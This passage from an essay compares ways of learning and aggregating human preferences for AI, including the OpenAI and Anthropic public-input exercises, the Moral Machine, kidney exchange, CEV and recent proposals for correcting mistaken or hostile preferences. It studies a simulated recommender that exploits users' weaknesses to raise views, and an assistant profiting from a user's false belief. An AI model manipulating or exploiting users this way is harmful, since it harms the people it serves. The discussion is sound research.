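Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. About half of the principles overlapped. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test of stereotypes across nine social categories. The result is encouraging, but the public's principles came from one group of Americans, and the organisers had removed hateful statements, so it does not show what an unfiltered vote would have produced.

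### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the company's rules for its models, the Model Spec, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This figure may overstate how well the rules match people's views, because the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

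People mostly agreed with OpenAI's rules on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mainly with the rules on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI proposed changes where people disagreed, and its internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The company warned that public input was less likely to change rules with higher authority, which made the ban on hateful content one of the hardest to change.

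According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI declined to allow it because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that change for further research and product work.

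OpenAI explained that it rejected these preferences because participants had judged individual answers without considering wider effects, such as mass manipulation or children's safety. It did not call the preferences false or hostile. This reasoning resembles an appeal to informed preferences, but OpenAI did not describe the risks to the participants and ask them again, or show them the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed. Protecting third parties is a stronger reason for the decision, because targeted manipulation could harm people who never wanted it, whatever the participants would have said after learning more.

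### What the public's reasons add

The same survey also asked people for their reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the criteria participants used to judge the answers. Each person rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add others. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

The researchers used language models to remove criteria that were irrelevant, unclear, self-contradictory or too subjective to apply, as well as comments such as "I like this". They did not remove criteria for being false or hostile, and instead relied on the ratings to judge them.

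In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants gave a negative average rating to the criterion that the model should comply as long as the advice stayed within the law. A shorter version of the list keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. For this prompt, the model should challenge the stereotype, warn of the legal risks, describe the business advantages of having women in leadership, and not encourage men-only advertisements. The crowd wanted the model to correct a false belief and refuse to help with discrimination. But this result reflects majority opinion, and a crowd that shared the manager's views could have reached the opposite one. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the biases of the dominant views among participants.

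In the full version, an answer that meets a criterion earns points according to the formula

points = average rating × n^(1/4)

where *n* is the number of people who rated the criterion. The total is then divided by the highest achievable score. Only the person who wrote an added criterion rated it. Suppose 16 people give "quote the official crime figures" an average of 5, and one person adds "warn that refugees bring crime" and rates it 10. The official figures earn 5 × 2 = 10 points and the warning earns 10 × 1 = 10. One resident with A's false belief, or with B's dislike, would count for as much as 16 people who moderately want accurate figures.

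Knowing people's reasons could still help a developer separate mistakes from values, since someone can check the claim "refugees bring crime" but not the instruction "don't make refugees welcome". In many of the criteria, people also ask for evidence, such as statistics from real trials for a question about universal basic income. These requests give a developer grounds for correcting an answer that the same people liked but that turns out to be false. However, the criteria predicted only a little over 60 per cent of individual choices between new answers, so people's stated reasons only partly explain their preferences.

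### The Moral Machine and the German rule

Other projects have learned moral priorities from votes. The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes failed. The characters in its scenarios differed in age, sex, fitness and social status, and included executives, homeless people and criminals. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

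Visitors usually preferred to save more lives, but they also spared higher-status characters roughly 35 percentage points more often than lower-status ones. Visitors were not asked why. Some may have believed that an executive's death would harm more people than a homeless person's, which is partly a factual claim, and others may simply have thought less of homeless people. The preference for high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality.

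*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) describes a working prototype built from 1.3 million people's answers to moral dilemmas. The system combines models of each person's choices to estimate how those people would vote on a new dilemma. A person's contempt for a homeless character counts in its calculation in the same way as a wish to save five people instead of one.

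An ethics commission appointed by the German government had taken the opposite approach in 2017. Its rules for automated driving prohibit choosing between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. Manufacturers may still program cars to reduce the number of people injured. Awad and colleagues noted that the rule conflicts with the strong public preference for sparing the young. They thought policymakers did not have to follow the public but would need to explain decisions that went against its preferences.

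The German rule is an input filter that works on features instead of motives, so it blocks the effect of prejudice against old people without anyone having to detect the prejudice. It also excludes the preference of a voter who would save a child because more years of life are at stake, a view that need not involve hostility or a mistake.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) applied people's moral judgements to kidney exchange, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm normally looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets may allow the same number.

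The researchers first asked people which features of patients should affect priority. They chose three of the suggested features: age, drinking before diagnosis, and other health problems. They gave each feature two values, which produced eight imaginary patients, and asked a new group to choose between them in pairs. The table shows how often people chose each of four of these patients.

| Age | Drinking | Other health problems | Chosen |
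|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 94.0% |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% |
| 30 | Frequent | None | 63.2% |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% |

The researchers estimated a weight for each kind of patient from these choices and used the weights only to break ties between sets of swaps with the same number of transplants. A prejudice among the voters could therefore affect who received a kidney, but could not reduce the number of transplants.

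The most important filtering took place before the vote. Race was not one of the three features, so nobody could vote against a patient because of race. Votes on those three could still reflect mistakes or hostility. Frequent drinking reduced a healthy 30-year-old's chance of selection from 94.0 to 63.2 per cent. Some people may have expected a drinker's new kidney to fail sooner, a belief doctors could check, and others may have thought that drinkers deserved less help. The weights combine the effects of both reasons. Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the study, and colleagues have since proposed correcting moral votes for ignorance and bias.

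### The pipelines compared

In the table, "stated" means the developer or organiser has published the policy, and "inferred" means the policy follows from how the pipeline works.

| Pipeline | Does it correct factual errors? | Does it exclude hostile preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Users' false premises, yes (stated); raters' own errors, no (inferred) | Partly, by selecting and instructing raters (stated) |
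| Llama 2 | Not separately (inferred) | Drops choices of unsafe over safe answers (stated), whatever the motive (inferred) |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | By default, by giving accurate information (stated) | Hateful content about protected groups, yes (stated); politely worded hostility, no (inferred) |
| Anthropic's constitution | By honest information, leaving the decision to the user (stated) | Illegal discrimination against users, yes; other cases by judgement (stated) |
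| Google's Gemini guidelines | Seriously harmful errors (stated) | Incitement to discrimination, yes (stated) |
| Collective Constitutional AI | No (inferred) | Hateful statements, yes (stated) |
| OpenAI's survey and CoVal | No (inferred) | Only if other participants outvote them (inferred) |
| Moral Machine voting system | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| German driving rule | No (inferred) | Yes, where they depend on personal features (inferred) |
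| Kidney exchange | No (inferred) | Only for features the designers left out (inferred) |

Content filters often remove mistaken and hostile preferences together. Suppose A and B submit the statement "The chatbot should warn people that refugees are criminals" to a public exercise. A moderator could reasonably delete it as hateful. Deleting it keeps a false and demeaning claim out of the rules, but it also treats A as hostile, and A never sees the crime figures that might have changed A's mind.

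## Proposals for how a value learner should treat mistaken preferences

Deleting a mistaken preference gives a value learner no information about what the person would want without the mistake. Researchers have proposed better responses. A good case for comparing them is one that de Font-Reaulx leaves unsolved, in which a person smokes only because they falsely believe that smoking hardly affects their health.

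de Font-Reaulx has a formula for the value of an outcome, which for this smoker comes to

V(smoking) = r + V(disease) × [P(disease | smoking) − P(disease | not smoking)]

where *r* is the enjoyment of smoking itself. Suppose *r* is 3 and disease is worth −40. If the smoker thinks the habit adds 1 percentage point to the risk of disease, smoking is worth 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. If it really adds 20 points, smoking is worth 3 − 8 = −5. Now the smoker asks a household assistant to order cigarettes.

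| Response | The smoker | Resident A | Resident B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | Gets the cigarettes | Counts as a no | Counts as a no |
| Inform, then ask again | Gets them if still keen after seeing the risk | Yes, if A accepts the crime figure | No |
| Ask what the person would want if the belief were false | Gets them only if they would want them at the true risk | Yes, if A answers sincerely | No |
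| Act on the predicted informed preference | Gets none | Yes | No |
| Use a standard other than preference | Gets none, if the standard is health | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard |

B opposes the hostel in the first four rows because B has the crime figure right.

The conditional question in the third row improves on a leaflet by letting A say what they would want at a 2 per cent risk without conceding that 2 per cent is correct. But somebody still has to establish the true figure, and A's answer does not do so. Kazeev and Phan therefore object that the method treats accuracy as a matter of preference. Acting on a prediction avoids the question, but quietly ordering nothing would be paternalistic.

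### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal would act on the predicted preferences of all humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B. Giving Fred box A, which is empty, would not help him. A helper could instead advise him, open both boxes, hand him box B, or secretly move the diamond into box A.

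Other extrapolations go much further, and Yudkowsky calls how far they go their *distance*. The distance is short if the person would readily agree once someone explained, medium if they would need long education and argument, and long if their present self could not understand the result at all. Resident A's support for the hostel is a short distance away if A trusts the crime figures.

Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". He included the last condition because a prediction of how someone would develop alone would leave out the social forces that make people nicer.

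Yudkowsky's proposal can remove some hostile wishes as well as mistaken ones. In another of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing so because Steve hurts people. Fred made up this justification, and his real motive is hatred. But he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his decision. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, and calls this a medium-distance extrapolation.

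B's dislike of refugees would disappear in the same way if B wished to lose it. It might also disappear if B had grown up among refugees, but that could be a change of character rather than the correction of an error. If B still stood by the dislike after all this, it would remain part of B's volition and could matter a great deal, because Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of wishes to count as well as the number of people who held them. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. He also thought that making something specific happen should take more agreement than preventing it. Twenty determined B residents might therefore block a hostel that 80 others mildly favoured, unless the refugees' own need for shelter outweighed their objection.

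If people's extrapolated wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. He was stricter about human helpers, who he thought should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons for the stricter rule were that people extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of interfering for others' good. He thought different precautions applied to a superhuman AI, but today's AI systems are also unreliable predictors, so the stricter rule seems right for them.

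### Correcting hostility and partiality

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, dealt with hostile wishes more directly in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He described a person's overall utility much as Ng did:

U = w + C × v

where *w* is the person's own well-being, *v* is someone else's, and *C* is how much the person cares about the other, which is negative for ill will. Suppose the hostel would raise B's own well-being by 1.8 and the refugees' by 20, and that B's *C* is −0.2. Then B's total is 1.8 − 4 = −2.2, as before. Russell was inclined to follow Harsanyi and have machines ignore negative values of *C*, which would make B's total 1.8.

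Russell also showed that envy and pride have the same mathematical effect as malice. Someone who minds being worse off than a neighbour gains when the neighbour loses, so a rule that ignored every negative *C* would also ignore much of people's concern with status. The rule might not apply to B, who may dislike living near refugees without caring how they fare. That dislike would be part of *w*, which Russell's machine counts.

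Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the kidney exchange study, proposed a broader correction with Joshua August Skorburg in *How AI Can AID Bioethics* (2021). They would model people's moral judgements and then predict what people would judge without ignorance, confusion or bias. Someone voting on who gets a kidney is ignorant if they misjudge how well drinkers do after a transplant. A resident who reads "a 2 per cent chance of more crime" as "2 per cent more crime" is confused. Bias includes partiality towards one's own group. For example, if B would welcome an equally large hostel for flood victims from the next town, B's objection to the refugees looks partial.

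Correcting for partiality makes more sense for moral votes than for preferences. Someone who says which patient *should* get a kidney usually claims to judge fairly, so if they favoured their own group, they failed by their own standard. They make no such claim when they say whom they would like as a neighbour. The town could therefore correct B's answer to "Should the hostel open?" on grounds that would not apply to "Do you want it to open?" Somebody still has to decide which kinds of partiality are errors, since few people think it wrong for parents to favour their own children.

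### Interests and negotiated norms

A system could also serve people's interests instead of their preferences. Gabriel points out that most accounts of well-being include health, security, education and relationships, so people disagree less about interests than about ultimate values. An assistant that did this would not help the smoker to smoke, and it would support the hostel for A, who would be safe and better off. But people aren't entitled to do everything that is in their interest. Stealing, for example, sometimes benefits the thief. Gabriel therefore thinks a system also needs moral principles to settle conflicts between people.

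Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such principles should replace preferences as the target. They accept informed preferences as a partial solution when people change their minds by learning. But people also change by choice, by gradual drift, or by adapting to oppression, and then their later preferences are not better informed than their earlier ones. They also point out that a stated preference may answer the wrong question. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but that doesn't show they think developers should build one.

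Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system serving one person should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it may misunderstand what the person wants, helps them make an informed choice, and puts their lasting values ahead of passing requests when the two conflict. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person out of anger, and it could refuse to take part. It would explain the crime figures to A. It could help B find a flat further from the hostel, but not help B frighten the refugees away.

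For systems that affect many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake, including the refugees, to negotiate the norms that the systems will follow. On one version of this idea, an agreement is fair if everyone benefits compared with a fair starting point. B could then use the dislike to demand payment for putting up with the hostel. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a more demanding version, on which norms need a justification that nobody could reasonably reject, and B's dislike would not count as one.

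Negotiation does not remove A's mistake. A thinks there is an even chance of losing 10 to crime, so A would value guards who prevented any rise in crime at 5, when they are really worth 0.2. If guards cost each resident 3, A would insist on a norm that wastes money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow systems to follow norms that people *would* agree to, and they defend giving copyright holders a veto partly by arguing that everyone might prefer it after understanding its benefits and drawbacks. If people must understand a norm before their agreement counts, this approach also relies on informed preferences.

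### Accuracy as a floor

Kazeev and Phan share the doubts about matching preferences but think negotiation is risky, because people with bad values may write those values into the norms. They propose fixed constraints instead. The system should aim for *competence*, which means solving the user's problem, while remaining factually accurate, honest and lawful. No benefit can outweigh these constraints, so the system must not give A a false reassurance, even if it would make A feel much better.

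Kazeev and Phan suggest measuring accuracy partly with forecasting scores instead of raters' approval. One common score squares the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. If crime rises near 2 per cent of similar hostels, a system that always predicts 50 per cent has an average penalty of 0.25, while one that always predicts 2 per cent has a penalty of about 0.02, whether or not the residents agree with the prediction.

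The honesty constraint also rules out deceiving people for their own good, for example by telling the smoker that smoking adds 60 points to the risk of disease when it actually adds 20. Kazeev and Phan regard this as the mirror image of sycophancy. They would still let the system choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor can.

Critics may object that accuracy, honesty and the other items in the floor are themselves the values of one culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of the floor comes from some tradition, but reply that each item can be tested independently of public opinion. For example, accuracy can be checked against reality, and competence against outcomes. Above the floor, they want systems to adapt to people's values wherever no such test shows that one side is right.

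This handles A well, but B is harder. Kazeev and Phan say that faithfully reproducing a population's misogyny violates the floor, and that their commitments would keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation. But B's dislike doesn't contradict any fact, and if residents may lawfully vote against a hostel, a system could count B's vote without saying anything false or breaking any law. Excluding that vote requires a principle of equal treatment, which is not one of the floor's four parts.

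### Not making people's beliefs worse

Kanwal and Tran propose a more modest rule, which covers what people come to believe and not only what the system says. For every belief *b* that influences a person's preferences, they require

E[error(b) at the next step] ≤ error(b) now

so that, on average, dealing with the system does not leave the person further from the truth. The rule reflects their earlier finding that students' educational preferences changed when someone corrected inaccurate folk theories behind them.

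Under this rule, a system could not show A a true but unusual story about a burglary if the story would probably raise A's estimate of the risk from 0.5 to 0.7. It could send a leaflet that lowers the estimate to 0.3, but not if the leaflet would also create a false fear about house prices, because the rule applies to each belief separately. The rule does not require the system to correct anyone's beliefs, though Kanwal and Tran say the system may correct them where the evidence is reliable. An assistant that kept ordering cigarettes for a smoker and never mentioned health would comply as long as the smoker's beliefs did not become less accurate.

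Kanwal and Tran limit the rule to factual error and exclude moral disagreement, so it does not apply to B. Another rule limits how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, compared with what would have happened otherwise. They admit that this comparison can be inappropriate when existing preferences involve structural harm, such as discrimination, and that intervention may then be justified. But they do not say which changes would count as improvements, so they leave B's case unresolved.

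The two rules can also conflict. Telling A the true figure raises the hostel's value to A from −3 to 1.8, a shift of 4.8. If the limit on any one shift were 3, a leaflet giving the true figure would exceed it. Designers could measure only changes in A's basic values, which the leaflet leaves the same, or compare the outcome under the system with the outcome in a town that informs everyone anyway. Kanwal and Tran leave both choices to designers. The first seems better, since a limit meant to prevent manipulation should not protect false beliefs.

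### Correction as a way to remove feedback

Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind people's answers correspond to anything real, whether correcting the answers might discard valuable information, and whether whoever controls the corrections could abuse that power to "intentionally remove inconvenient feedback".

The town could abuse such corrections even if every one were accurate. If 10 of the hostel's 40 supporters favour it only because they wrongly expect it to bring a new bus route, the town could change the result by choosing whose mistakes to look for.

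| Mistakes corrected | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 |
| Opponents' mistakes about crime | 20 | 80 |
| Supporters' mistakes about the bus | 70 | 30 |
| Both | 30 | 70 |

An official who wanted the hostel could cite the second row, one who opposed it could cite the third, and both could truthfully say that every correction was accurate. The town could make such selective correction harder by deciding which beliefs to check before anyone sees the votes, checking both sides equally, and publishing the original count beside the corrected one. Asking residents again is a better safeguard than adjusting their votes for them, because they can then reject a correction they think is wrong.

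Refusing to correct anything also leaves someone with power over the outcome. Whoever spread the rumour about crime has already influenced the vote, and counting A's answer unchanged preserves that influence.

### Knowing people's mistakes and exploiting them

A system that can correct a mistake can also take advantage of it. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day and succeeds if the user watches to the end. Each video had some features that matched users' real preferences and others, such as cliffhangers, that exploited their weaknesses. Users gained only from the first kind. The chance of watching to the end was

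exp(−D² − E²)

where *D* is how far the video was from the user's preferences and *E* how far it was from the user's weaknesses. The value to the user was 10 − 100*D*², compared with 0 for doing something else.

On average across 150 simulated users, a system that aimed for views and knew both users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, but left them worse off by about 2.4 a day. A system with the same knowledge that chose the video each user would like best got them to finish only about 46 per cent, but left them better off by about 3. Among the systems that aimed for views, the one that started with only users' preferences did the least harm, and the one that started with only their weaknesses offered much worse videos at first. Gorman and Armstrong concluded that learning people's values directly is safer than learning their biases and working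 backwards to their values.

The simulation supports at least as well the conclusion that a system's goal matters more than whether it knows people's weaknesses. Every system that pursued views learned the missing information as it ran and became equally harmful, so ignorance protected people only temporarily. The system that did the most good also knew those weaknesses but had a different goal. Armstrong's advice is also hard to follow because, as he had earlier proved, behaviour cannot reveal values without added assumptions. One assumption he and Gorman suggest is that a person might want their own unconscious prejudices and fears disregarded, which would apply to B only if B did not stand by the dislike.

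A would pay up to 5 for insurance that pays 10 if crime rises, although the policy is worth only 0.2. If a company's assistant discovered A's mistake, the company could earn more by selling A a policy than by mentioning the police figures. Kanwal and Tran's rule would not prevent this, because the sale need not make A's estimate less accurate. Kazeev and Phan come closer to preventing it, since they count strategically incomplete answers as dishonest.

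### When the system has its facts wrong

The system's own figure may also be wrong. Residents may know about thefts that nobody reported to the police, so 40 worried answers are some evidence about crime as well as about what people want. Conitzer and colleagues mention research suggesting that groups can judge facts well by voting, partly because people with different experience are less likely to miss something important. A system that replaced all 40 estimates with its own would lose that evidence, and if its figure was wrong, it would misjudge all 40 people.

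How confident the system needs to be in its own estimate depends on what is at stake for each person. Suppose it considers only two estimates of the chance that the hostel will increase crime, its own figure of 0.02 and A's figure of 0.5. A should oppose the hostel if the chance is above 0.2, and the system's average estimate reaches 0.2 when it gives A's figure a 37.5 per cent chance of being right. Below 37.5 per cent, it can still conclude that the hostel is good for A. But for a resident who values the hostel at 22 without more crime and −988 with it, a chance of only about 0.4 per cent that A's figure is right would justify voting no.

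A town that cannot determine the risk could open the hostel for a trial year and see whether crime rises. One year in one town would not distinguish a 2 per cent risk from a 5 per cent risk, but combined with records from similar hostels elsewhere, the results could show whether the system or A was closer to the truth.
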